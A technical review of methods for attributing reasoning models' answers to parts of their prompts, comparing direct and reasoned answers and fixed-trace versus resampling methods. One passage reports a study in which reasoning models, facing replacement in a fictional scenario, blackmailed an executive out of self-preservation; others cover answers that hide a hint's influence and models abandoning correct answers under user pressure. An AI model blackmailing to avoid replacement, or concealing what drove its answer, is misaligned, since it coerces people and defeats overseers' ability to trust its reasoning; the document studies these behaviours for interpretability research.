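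Garcia then kept the reasoning correct but made the answer line wrong. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces followed it 98% of the time. The effect was weaker in larger models. Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line 48% of the time, Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters) 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. In a separate run, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% when it came before the question.

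These models still needed the steps to find the answer. When Garcia stopped two of them after the first step of their own solutions, fewer than 5% of the answers they would eventually get right were already available. A model can therefore work out an answer step by step and, once it has written the answer down, copy it and give little attention to the steps.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that newer models can often answer correctly from reasoning that doesn't state the answer. They gave Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models finished reasoning for multiple-choice questions, with every sentence that declared the answer removed. In the pairing of models they report for this test, accuracy did not change detectably on MMLU-Pro or medical exam questions and fell by about half a point on logic questions. As they cut more text from the end of the reasoning,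 accuracy declined steadily, with no sudden drop where a conclusion would be.

This is compatible with Garcia's results, since Qwen 2.5-3B also kept 96% accuracy without the answer line. A model may follow a wrong answer line even if it doesn't need a correct one. Wang and Wei did not test wrong answer lines. In their closest experiment, they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one throughout the reasoning, and the models chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time.

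Results from tests that insert errors into finished solutions are most at risk, especially with models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. When Garcia repeated a test of the kind Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, removing the answer line eliminated most of the apparent importance of the last steps. Li and colleagues' replacement test could have a similar problem if a stated answer remained elsewhere in the trace. Cox and colleagues' misleading traces are less vulnerable because the implied answer never appeared in them.

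Early-answering probes can also mislead at any cut after the model has written down an answer. If the third sentence of the retention trace reads "so the best estimate is about 75%", the model may copy that figure at every later cut. A long run of 75s would then be weak evidence about whether the model was still weighing the sources. Cuts before that sentence don't have this problem, and neither does the direct answer, because there is no earlier answer in the trace to copy. The auditor should note where each trace first states an answer and report the cuts before and after that point separately. For later cuts, the auditor can delete the stated answer and see whether the model still gives 75.

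## Comparing what drives the answer with and without reasoning

To test whether a direct-answer attribution also explains the reasoned answer, researchers have to make the same change to the prompt twice, once with the model answering immediately and once with it reasoning first. Several studies from 2026 come close, but none of the five below reports the full test, which would score each part of many prompts in both modes and correlate the two sets of scores. They compare labels, answers, or the effect of one kind of input. Some found that an input's influence stays about the same when the model reasons, while others found that it grows or almost disappears.

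### Sign, order and size

Two sets of attributions can agree in sign, in order or in size. The table below repeats the direct-answer attributions for the retention thread next to three invented sets of reasoned-answer attributions.

| Message | Direct answer | Reasoned: only signs agree | Reasoned: signs and order agree | Reasoned: sizes agree too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | +51 | +12 | +28 | +49 |
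| Partner | +15 | +20 | +9 | +16 |
| Bank | −6 | −9 | −2 | −5 |
| Customer | −7 | −4 | −5 | −8 |

If only the signs agree, the auditor can say that the analyst's message made 75 more likely, but would be wrong to call it the strongest influence. If the order also agrees, the auditor can name the strongest influence, but would overstate its effect as 51 points instead of 28. The direct figures are good estimates for the reasoned answer only if the sizes agree.

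The scores can also have the same order but different signs. If reasoning lowered every score in the first column by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same, but the partner's message would go from +15 to −5. A high correlation doesn't show that the sizes agree either, since halving every score leaves the correlation at 1.

Four messages can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will match completely by chance about 4% of the time and put the same message first 25% of the time. A convincing test of whether the rankings agree therefore needs many prompts.

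### Rewriting the analyst's message

The closest comparison comes from the experiment behind the retention thread, in which Pradhan and Goley wrote the analyst's message in six ways. One version gives only an estimate. Another describes a sensible method and reports plausible statistics. A third keeps that method but reports an impossible result, a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. The rest use no statistics or describe a method that doesn't suit the task. The researchers also built similar threads about advertising returns and the spread of a disease.

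They measured how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources toward the analyst:

reliance = (estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. The effect of presentation is reliance on the fuller message minus reliance on the bare one. In this report's terms, this difference is a perturbation attribution for how the message is written, computed by replacing text.

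Most of the paper's evidence about mechanism comes from forced direct answers. The researchers wrote the opening of Qwen3-32B's answer themselves, so that the next token had to be the first digit of its estimate, and then used causal tracing. They added random noise to the model's representation of the words describing the analyst's method and statistics, which disturbed the predicted digit. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original prediction came back. If restoring the activations at a layer brings the prediction back, the prediction depends on information at that layer.

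The analyst's description mattered a lot when the other three sources disagreed with the analyst, and hardly at all when most of them agreed. The recovery curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost the same, which suggests the model processed both similarly.

The first digit is a coarse measure of an estimate. Estimates of 70 and 75 both begin with 7, so this method would not detect the difference between the direct and reasoned answers in the running example. In the disease thread, a rise from 2.0% to 10.5% lowers the first digit from 2 to 1. This coarseness matters less for causal tracing, which measures how closely a prediction returns to its original value, than for an auditor who wants to know which way an estimate moved.

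The researchers ran the threads in four models with thinking on and off to see whether the same pattern appears when models reason. The results below are averages over the three subjects, for threads in which every other source disagreed with the analyst.

| Model | Effect of presentation, thinking off | Effect of presentation, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
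| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The effect has the same sign with and without reasoning in all four models. Its size is also similar in the three Claude models, but in Qwen it more than doubles with reasoning, from 0.11 to 0.24. If the analyst says 49% and the other sources average 82%, the smaller effect would move Qwen's estimate by less than 4 points and the larger one by about 8. Someone who measured only Qwen's direct answers would miss more than half of the effect on its reasoned answers.

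Qwen relied on the fuller message about equally in both modes, but it relied on the bare message much less when it reasoned (by 0.14). So its average answer to the original prompt hardly changed, while the attribution doubled, because an attribution also depends on the answer to the edited prompt. Haiku, by contrast, relied less on the analyst in every version when it reasoned, which changed its answers but left the effect of presentation about the same.

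These figures may understate the difference between direct and reasoned answers. The earlier tests of no-think modes suggest that the models may have discussed the sources in their visible replies even with thinking off. If so, the figures compare two amounts of reasoning. The forced answers in the causal tracing could not include such discussion, but the researchers used them only to study the mechanism.

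The averages may also hide a difference within the retention thread. Pradhan and Goley report that reliance on the analyst differed by at most 0.03 between valid and impossible statistics for every model in both modes, and conclude that reasoning doesn't correct the error. But they also calculated each source's share of the total influence on models with reasoning on, where 25% would mean equal influence. For Sonnet 4.5 in the retention thread, the analyst's share was 66% with valid statistics but 44% with either impossible statistics or none. In the advertising thread, it was 87% with valid statistics and 88% with impossible ones.

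Sonnet therefore seems to have given the impossible statistics no credit on the retention thread, where the flaw is easiest to see. Without the same breakdown for runs with thinking off, it isn't clear whether reasoning caused this. If it did, an attribution computed on the direct answer would overstate the statistics' influence on this thread.

The researchers write that their causal tracing shows the model's state before reasoning is enough to produce the failure, but not that this state is what operates during extended reasoning. One of their results supports this caution. They trained activation probes to tell a suitable method from an unsuitable one and tested them on a subject the probes had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the score in Qwen fell from 0.83 at the end of the prompt to 0.64 just after the reasoning trace. In OLMo 3.1 32B Think, an open reasoning model, it fell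 from 0.92 to 0.71. The information was easy to read before reasoning but harder to read when the model answered, perhaps because the trace had already turned it into a judgment about the analyst.

The study provides less evidence about whether reasoning changes the order of influences. In both modes, a suitable method influenced the answer much more than a bare claim or unsuitable jargon, so the versions ranked broadly the same. But an auditor usually wants to rank the four sources against each other. The experiment also varied the other sources' figures, so the same design could produce that ranking in both modes.

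Another result is closer to the missing correlation. The researchers calculated how much each of Qwen's internal components favored the analyst's figure over that of the other sources, again from the forced first digit. These contributions closely predicted how the model's estimates shifted, with correlations of 0.98 for advertising and 0.88 for disease. But the correlations concern shifts between versions of a thread, so they don't show whether the four messages within one thread have the same relative influence in both modes.

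### Matching labels and matching forecasts

Attribution can also trace a mistake in the model's reply back to the prompt. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took the logit of the first wrong token in a reply and subtracted the logit of a correct alternative. It then divided the difference among the earlier tokens using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit back through the network's calculation without removing anything from the prompt.

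In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "golden halls". The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did too little to suppress the comma. The researchers sorted such failures into three types, in which the model gave relevant words too little weight, gave irrelevant words too much, or did both.

Tan and colleagues turned thinking off for most of their study, so they repeated 21 of the instruction-following cases with it on. The annotations were identical in 16 cases. In four others, the wrong token or its correct alternative changed, and in the remaining one the model never stopped writing. They conclude that their method is robust to the thinking setting.

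The labels are too broad to show much about attributions. The first type made up 70% of labeled cases with thinking off and 58% with thinking on, so two unrelated sets of labels with these proportions would match about half the time. Two cases can also get the same label even when the model neglected different words in each.

The labels also depend on judgment. Before the two annotators agreed on definitions, they chose the same type for only seven of 18 instruction-following cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 20 of 24 coding cases. The match between modes, 16 of 21, is therefore roughly as good as the labeling allows, and the comparison could miss real differences.

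The method would miss some of them because it works back from one token and treats all earlier text as fixed. Once the model has written a trace, the method therefore leaves out the mediated effect. The sample also includes only mistakes that changing one token would fix, made by a very small model on tasks that need little calculation. At most, these cases suggest that a small model often makes the same broad type of mistake in both modes.

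Sarfati and colleagues came closer to the procedure an auditor would use, because they removed whole news articles from prompts. Their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model reads several articles, reasons, and gives an answer with the probability that it is right. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, for a total of 1,303 removals. In another 489 tests, they inserted a misleading article instead.

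For all 1,792 changes, the researchers used the probability that the model stated after reasoning. They collected the forced answers in a separate experiment, using a larger model with 32 billion parameters and unedited prompts. They therefore measured how articles influence reasoned forecasts and how similar direct and reasoned forecasts are, but not how articles influence direct forecasts.

This limits how far an auditor can rely on the paper's claim that forced answering is a "near-exact proxy" for the larger model's answer and confidence. The description is too strong for the answer, given the match rates of 56–67% described earlier. For confidence, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.90, depending on the question set. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.982, but that measures agreement between two ways of reading a direct answer, from the logits and from what the model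 wrote out.

Even the 0.90 correlation is little help in judging attributions, because it compares different questions. Suppose reasoned confidence varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With a correlation of 0.90, it would still typically differ by about 9 points from the value predicted from forced confidence (20 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.7). The researchers counted an article as high-impact if removing it changed the stated probability by more than 5 points. The mismatch between modes could cancel out when an auditor subtracts the confidence on one version of a question from the confidence on another, or it could hide the article's effect completely.

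Their measure of an article's influence uses the stated probability of whatever answer the model gives, so it can miss a change of answer. If removing an article changes the forecast from one candidate at 60% to another at 60%, the measured effect is zero, even though the article decided the answer. Measuring the probability of a fixed answer, as the leave-one-out formula does, would avoid this.

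Random variation between completions could also account for many of the larger effects. The researchers averaged three completions for each version of a prompt, and 460 of the 1,303 removals (35%) changed the average by more than 5 points. If the stated probability typically varied by about 6.5 points between completions of the same prompt, chance alone would produce roughly that share.

The experiment on the larger model suggests how reasoning might change an attribution. For 67% of the questions, reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading answer. If it always did this by the same rule, leave-one-out scores would keep their signs and order but change in size, as in the earlier example where every probability rose together. The other third of the questions didn't fit this pattern, and nobody has checked whether edited prompts do.

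Much of the data for the missing test already exists. Someone could give the smaller model the 354 original prompts and the 1,303 shortened ones, make it answer each one without reasoning, and correlate the changes caused by shortening with those the researchers measured after reasoning. This would take only 1,657 short runs, because the runs with reasoning are already done. Tracking the probability of one fixed answer in both modes and sampling more traces would improve the test. The auditor should also compute the reasoned attributions twice, because a low correlation between direct and reasoned scores means little if two sets of reasoned scores don't agree with each other.

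### When a user disputes the answer

Reasoning can also make an input much less influential. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested what happens when a user disputes a model's answer without offering new evidence. They asked a question and followed it with eight challenges, such as asking "Are you sure?", claiming expertise, or suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B abandoned a correct answer with thinking on and off.

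| Questions | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | 30.1% | 12.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | 37.1% | 17.5% |

User pressure shifted answers in the same direction in both modes, but it changed the answer more than twice as often when the model didn't think first. An auditor who tested only direct answers would rightly conclude that users can talk the model out of a correct answer, but would greatly overstate how often this happens in ordinary use.

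The rates don't isolate the user's influence. All eight follow-ups applied some pressure, so the rates include any changes that simply asking again would have caused. The two modes also received identical input only for the opening question, because every challenge came after the model's own earlier replies, which could differ between modes.

With thinking on, about half of the first answer changes came after a trace that still supported the correct answer. In one example, the user asked "Are you sure?", and the model worked through the options again in its trace and settled on C, but then answered D. The challenge didn't change the trace's conclusion in these cases, so the change looks more like a direct effect of the conversation on the final answer. An auditor who studied only how the challenge changed the trace would miss these cases.

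Li and colleagues also measured the probability of each letter immediately after such traces. The correct letter was the most likely in 84% of cases, with an average probability of 0.82, even though the model's reply was wrong. They conclude that something overrides the correct answer while the model writes its reply. Chance may explain part of this, since a model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.82 will sometimes write another, and the researchers had selected cases in which it did.

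Either way, an auditor can conveniently get a score by forcing the model to give a letter at the end of a complete trace, but in most of these cases that letter would have differed from the answer the user saw. It is safer to let the model write its ordinary reply, at least for a sample of traces, and check that it matches the forced letter.

### When a word loses its influence

A single word can lose nearly all of its influence when a model reasons. When someone says "Some boys play", listeners usually infer that not all of them do, although the sentence would also be logically true if every boy played. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". A "yes" reflects the everyday reading, and a "no" reflects the literal one.

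The researchers kept each model's weights and the questions the same and changed only the amount of thinking. On 300 questions about the word "some", Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading 38.8% of the time with thinking off and 1.1% of the time with thinking on. Qwen3-32B's rate fell by 55.6 percentage points when thinking was turned on.

This experiment doesn't compute attributions, but we can approximate them from its results if we also assume that Qwen3-8B never concludes "not all" when the speaker says "All boys play". Replacing "some" with "all" would then lower the rate of that conclusion by about 39 points for the direct answer and by about one point for the reasoned answer. The direct-answer attribution would make "some" look important, although the word hardly affects what the model concludes after thinking.

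The amount of thinking also mattered. In a smaller set of questions, Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after different numbers of tokens and compared the results with those from thinking off. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the everyday reading. For "or", the everyday reading is that "A or B" means "not both".

| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
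|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

The everyday reading of "some" became much more common after a little thinking, then almost disappeared as the model thought for longer. Part of the early rise could come from the phrase about limited time that the researchers inserted to stop the model. But the everyday reading also rose when they used an early-answering probe on complete traces, from 35.8% to 52.0% after 128 tokens, before falling to 1.1%. A reasoned-answer attribution for "some" could therefore be larger or smaller than the direct one, depending on how long the model thinks. An attribution computed at a low effort setting may not hold at a high one.

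With thinking, 30 of 40 open reasoning models shifted toward literal readings of "some", "or" or both, while four shifted the other way. GPT-5 chose the everyday reading of "some" 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it 8.9 points more often with thinking than without.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, more thinking raised the everyday reading of "some" by 21.2 points when the model answered yes or no, but lowered it by 5.1 points when the model chose among three options. The answer format may not be the only cause, because the three-option version also changed the question slightly, from what the speaker believes to what follows from the sentence. Still, an auditor who rewrites a question as yes-or-no to get a cleaner direct answer should use the same wording for the reasoned answer.

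Thinking also helped Qwen3-8B with inferences that depend on context. Its accuracy rose by 17.5 points on a set of replies that imply yes or no without stating it. The model therefore seems to use one kind of cue less when it reasons and another kind more.

### No common correction

Reasoning is unlikely to change every input's influence by the same factor, so an auditor probably can't correct direct-answer attributions by rescaling them all by a single measured factor. In Qwen3-32B, which appears in three of these studies, reasoning roughly doubled the effect of how the analyst's message was written, cut the rate at which the model gave in to a user by more than half, and made the everyday reading of "some" much rarer.

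These results come from different tasks and measures, so they don't show how the inputs would compare within one prompt. But changes of this kind could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose the documentation in the analyst's message moves a direct estimate by 4 points and a user's objection moves it by 8. If reasoning changed these effects by the same proportions as in the studies, they would become about 9 and 3 points. Both effects would keep their signs, but the auditor would have named the wrong input as the stronger influence.

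The studies give the most support to the claim that an effect has the same sign with and without reasoning. They give some support, in particular models, to the claim that it has the same size. They give almost none to the claim that the parts of a prompt keep the same order of influence, which none of the studies tests.

| Study | Change to the input | How the answers were compared | Main result | What it supports |
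|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and Goley | Rewrote the analyst's message | Estimates with thinking off and on | Effect of 0.48 and 0.50 in Opus 4.5, 0.11 and 0.24 in Qwen3-32B | Sign in four models; similar size in the three Claude models |
| Tan and colleagues | None; traced wrong tokens back to earlier text | Labels for each failure with thinking off and on | 16 of 21 cases matched | The same broad type of failure; no test of sign, order or size |
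| Sarfati and colleagues | Removed or inserted news articles | Stated probability after reasoning only | No direct answers to the edited prompts | No test of transfer |
| Li and colleagues | Added a user's objections | Final answers with thinking off and on | 30.1% and 12.0% of answers changed on general knowledge | Sign, but not size |
| Kou and colleagues | None; varied the amount of thinking | Chosen reading with thinking off and on | Everyday reading of "some" fell from 38.8% to 1.1% in Qwen3-8B | Indirect evidence against transfer of size |

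## Tracing influence through the written reasoning

When a direct-answer attribution may not hold for the reasoned answer, the auditor can delete a message and sample new reasoning traces to measure how much the message influences the reasoned answer. This sampling takes computation, and it doesn't show which steps of the reasoning carried the message's influence.

Two kinds of method can trace influence through the written reasoning. Fixed-trace methods calculate how much each earlier piece of text in one recorded trace contributed to each later one. Resampling methods make the model write new text from chosen points in the trace. Fixed-trace methods need far less computation, but only resampling shows what the model would have written instead.

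### Why the last steps get the credit

Suppose a recorded trace ends with "My best estimate is 70%", and the model copies that figure as its answer. An ordinary attribution of the answer then gives most of the credit to the end of the trace and very little to the four messages.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. Qwen3-8B had to find several facts scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly both directly and after reasoning. The researchers attributed its answers with a form of relevance propagation, as Tan and colleagues did. The reasoning trace received about 80% of the credit when it was short and over 90% when it was long. When they ranked only the prompt's tokens, the top 10% included 26% of the important ones for direct answers and less than 10% of them with extended reasoning.

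It is reasonable for the scores to credit the trace with a large direct effect, because the model gets most of what it needs from the trace by the time it answers. However, the scores leave out the prompt's mediated effect through the trace. The drop from 26% is more of a problem for an auditor, because it means ignoring the trace and ranking only the prompt's tokens doesn't fix the attribution.

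### Multiplying influence along paths

One repair is to attribute every step of the trace as well as the answer, then combine the results. Walker and Ewetz (2025) do this with a method called CAGE, described in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. The full procedure is short:

1. Split the prompt and the model's output into sentences.
2. For each output sentence, score the influence of every earlier sentence, for example by removing each one and measuring the drop in log-probability.
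3. Replace negative scores with zero.
4. Divide each sentence's scores by their sum, so that the influences on it add up to 1.
5. Starting with the first output sentence, add each prompt sentence's direct share to the shares that reach the output sentence through earlier output.
6. Read off the totals for the sentence that gives the answer.

If a(s→t) is the share from step 4, the total influence of prompt sentence p on output sentence t is

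total(p→t) = a(p→t) + Σ_s a(s→t) × total(p→s)

where the sum covers the output sentences s that come before t. This is the same as multiplying the shares along every path from p to t and adding up the products. With all the shares in a matrix A, the totals for every sentence are A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the model reasons about the retention thread in three steps, the last of which is its answer:

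- **Step 1:** The analyst's 75% rests on sales records, unlike the partner's 85%.
- **Step 2:** Two other sources are below 50%, so 75% may be too high.
- **Step 3:** My best estimate is 70%.

The invented scores below treat each message as one sentence. Each row shows the influences on one step.

| Step | Analyst | Partner | Bank | Customer | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 | | |
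| Step 2 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | |
| Step 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Once the negative scores become zero, each row adds up to 10, so the shares are the scores divided by 10. The bank's message has no direct influence on step 3, but three paths connect them:

- Through step 1: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- Through step 2: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- Through step 1 and then step 2: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

The bank's total is 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the analyst, 0.18 for the partner and 0.12 for the customer, and the four totals add up to 1. An attribution of the answer alone would have credited only the analyst's message, with a share of 0.1.

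These totals are shares of credit, so the bank's 0.24 doesn't mean that deleting its message would lower the probability of 70 by 24 points. They also omit negative influence. The partner's message made step 2 less likely, but CAGE turns that −2 into zero and reports only the partner's positive influence. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because scores multiplied along many paths can otherwise cancel out or change sign repeatedly. In their tests, relaxing this rule made the attributions less faithful.

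Multiplication also assumes that influence passes along a path in proportion. A message that affects the wording of a step, but not the part that matters for the answer, would still receive credit.

### Faster tracing and signed scores

Attributing each token of a long trace separately can take hours. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, treats a whole stretch of text as one target. It first attributes the final answer to all the earlier text. It then attributes the trace, giving each token a weight equal to the credit it received in the first round, and can repeat this for further rounds. The prompt's credit is

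w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

where w₀ is the credit the prompt receives directly from the answer, w₁ and w₂ come from later rounds, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares that went to the trace in the first two rounds.

Each round takes about as much computation as one forward pass. For a 5,000-token output, FlashTrace finished in under 20 seconds, while the fastest older method took more than 38 minutes.

The researchers used only one extra round in their main tests. If the trace receives 90% of the credit in the first round and 80% in the second, the prompt has received 28% (10% plus 20% of the remaining 90%) and the other 72% is still in the trace. This doesn't affect the ranking of the messages if further rounds would divide that 72% in similar proportions, but it could if one message had its effect early in a long chain of steps.

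FlashTrace's scores can't be negative either. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed *DeltaTrace* to give signed scores. They run the model twice over the same recorded response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text token. A single backward pass then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the tokens.

Ordinary backward passes use the slope at one point, which is accurate only for very small changes. For example, if the input to a squaring function rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9. The slope at 3 is 6, which would give a rise of 12 instead of 8. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the line between the two points, (9 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 4, which gives exactly 8. When two inputs to a multiplication change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. The token scores therefore sum to the measured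 change, and an auditor can total them for each message.

In the retention thread, DeltaTrace could show that the bank's message made the recorded response less likely, which neither CAGE nor FlashTrace can do. The meaning of its scores depends on the target. If the target is only the answer, the scores divide up a direct effect for one trace. If the target is the whole response, they show how the messages affected the joint probability of this trace and answer.

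### Structural equations for one trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a simpler method called AttriCoT. It removes pieces of the prompt and trace, measures how the log-probability of every later piece changes, and fits one equation for each piece of output:

log-probability of piece t ≈ γ(t) + Σ_s α(s,t) × [prompt piece s is present] + Σ_r β(r,t) × [earlier output piece r is present]

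Each bracket equals 1 if its piece is present and 0 if the auditor has removed it. The coefficients α and β are the attributions, and γ is a constant. One forward pass gives the log-probabilities of all later pieces, so a prompt with four parts and a trace of 100 sentences needs about 105 passes.

By default, AttriCoT removes one piece at a time, so without the optional penalty on large coefficients, the fitted coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. The equations add information only when the auditor also removes pairs of pieces, which improved the results only slightly.

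The coefficients describe direct influence between pieces. An auditor can't simply multiply them along paths, because each equation gives the probability of a sentence based on which earlier sentences are present. For example, a message that makes step 1 less probable doesn't remove step 1 from a recorded trace.

AttriCoT also showed that the prompt's influence, relative to that of the earlier output, started high and then fell, but usually rose again between the middle of the output and about four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking a result against the question, and they plan to test this. Whatever the cause, an auditor who attributes only the opening of a trace could miss much of the prompt's direct influence.

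### What a good deletion score shows

Researchers usually test these methods by deletion. They rank the parts of the prompt, remove them in order from the highest ranked, and recompute the probability of the same recorded response after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability drops early. The table shows one such measure for Qwen3-8B, reported by Liang and colleagues. Lower scores are better.

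| Task | Leave-one-out | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.380 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.249 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Retrieving eight facts from a long text | 0.499 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace scored best on 10 of the 13 tasks. On the mathematics problems, FlashTrace barely improved on the 0.354 scored by an older method without recursive tracing. CAGE was not in this comparison, but it improved the deletion scores of all five attribution methods that Walker and Ewetz combined it with.

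The tests tend to favor methods that resemble them. DeltaTrace and its deletion test both replace text with the end-of-text token. Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT by removing pieces of text and measuring the drop in log-probability, which is also how AttriCoT computes its scores. They compared it with a rival method that blocks attention to a sentence instead of removing it. AttriCoT beat the better version of that method by 3–19% on grade-school mathematics, but the two were less than 4% apart on logic puzzles.

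Other tests compare the attribution with the parts of the prompt that a person would need to answer the question. On one set of questions, Liang and colleagues counted how often a method found every supporting fact. FlashTrace did so on 75% of the questions and DeltaTrace on 85%, but two older methods reached 85% and 88%. Walker and Ewetz used a measure that is higher when every relevant sentence gets about the same credit. Starting from leave-one-out, CAGE raised that score from 0.23 to 0.43 for Qwen3-8B. An attribution that spread credit equally across the relevant sentences would score well even if the model had relied mostly on one of them.

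The deletion test has a more basic limit for auditors because it keeps the recorded response fixed. Suppose the retention trace mentions the analyst's 2,400 accounts. Without the analyst's message, the model has no source for that number, so the log-probability of this trace might fall by 30. But the model could write a different trace, subtract 15 points from the partner's 85% to correct for optimism, and still answer 70.

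A message can also have a small effect on the recorded trace but a large effect on the answer. Suppose the model always writes the recorded trace when the customer's message is present. Without that message, it writes the same trace half of the time, and otherwise writes one that differs from the second sentence onward and ends in 75. The log-probability of the recorded trace falls by only 0.69, the logarithm of 2, but the probability of answering 70 falls by half. A fixed-trace method would correctly rank the analyst's message far above the customer's by effect on the recorded text, even though the customer's message has the larger effect on the answer.

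### Resampling from a sentence

To find out what the model would write instead, the auditor has to let it write. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for individual sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They chose 10 hard mathematics problems that a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, and recorded one right and one wrong trace for each. The method works as follows for a given sentence:

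1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, according to a model that measures similarity.
3. Cut the trace just after the original sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, so it shows that a sentence changed the answers but not in which direction. Step 2 is necessary because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those runs provide little evidence of what would happen without the original sentence.

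The researchers compared this with the early-answering probe, under which calculations were the most important sentences. When the model could continue reasoning, plans and changes of direction mattered more. In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits are in the base-16 number 66666. It was initially heading toward 20, which is wrong. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and from there it was much more likely to reach the right answer, 19. The early-answering probe did not show that this sentence mattered because the model had not yet done the calculation.

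Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads the model to write later. Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects between sentences by blocking attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for later ones changed. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the difference is sampling noise, but an auditor shouldn't substitute one for the other.

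The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Covering every sentence of one trace would take about 14,400 continuations. If each continuation averages half the length of a trace, that comes to around 30 million tokens.

### Deleted steps and handwritten edits

Removing a sentence can make it look unimportant even when its content matters, because the model may write the same thing later. For example, if the auditor removes "The partner offered no data" from the retention trace, the model might make the same point three sentences later and reach the same answer.

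In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address cases where a sentence's content returns after the sentence is resampled. They resample again from the point where the content returns, and repeat this until it no longer does. The number of attempts is the sentence's resilience. They then measure the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the content never returns.

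They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes used blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how the models responded. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect, but this may be partly built into the test, since a trace that never contains a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail.

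Handwritten edits can also mislead. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the traces, some handwritten and others taken from other models or from the same model's other traces. These insertions had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and picked those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

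This is probably because the model ignores or corrects text that doesn't fit what came before. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. An auditor who pastes in a handwritten doubt about the analyst and sees no change has therefore learned little about how much a doubt the model wrote itself would matter. The same problem may affect the earlier experiment in which Zhou and colleagues added a false claim of an error and the model nearly always recovered.

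### How a hint builds up in the trace

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study mediated effects. A reasoning model answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without one. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

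They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so its influence must have come through the text the model had written.

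This shows that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, but not how large the mediated effect is. The researchers picked traces that ended in the hinted answer, and pasting in more of such a trace would usually make that answer more likely even if the model had written the trace without a hint.

In the earlier worked example, the hint's mediated effect was 10.5 points, but pasting in only a trace that argued for B would have raised the model's rate of answering B by 66.5 points, from its usual 13.5% to 80%. To estimate the mediated effect, the auditor has to paste in a random sample of the hinted traces, whatever answer they reach, and compare the results with those for unhinted traces.

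Another result is less affected by this selection. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The hint may therefore work partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.
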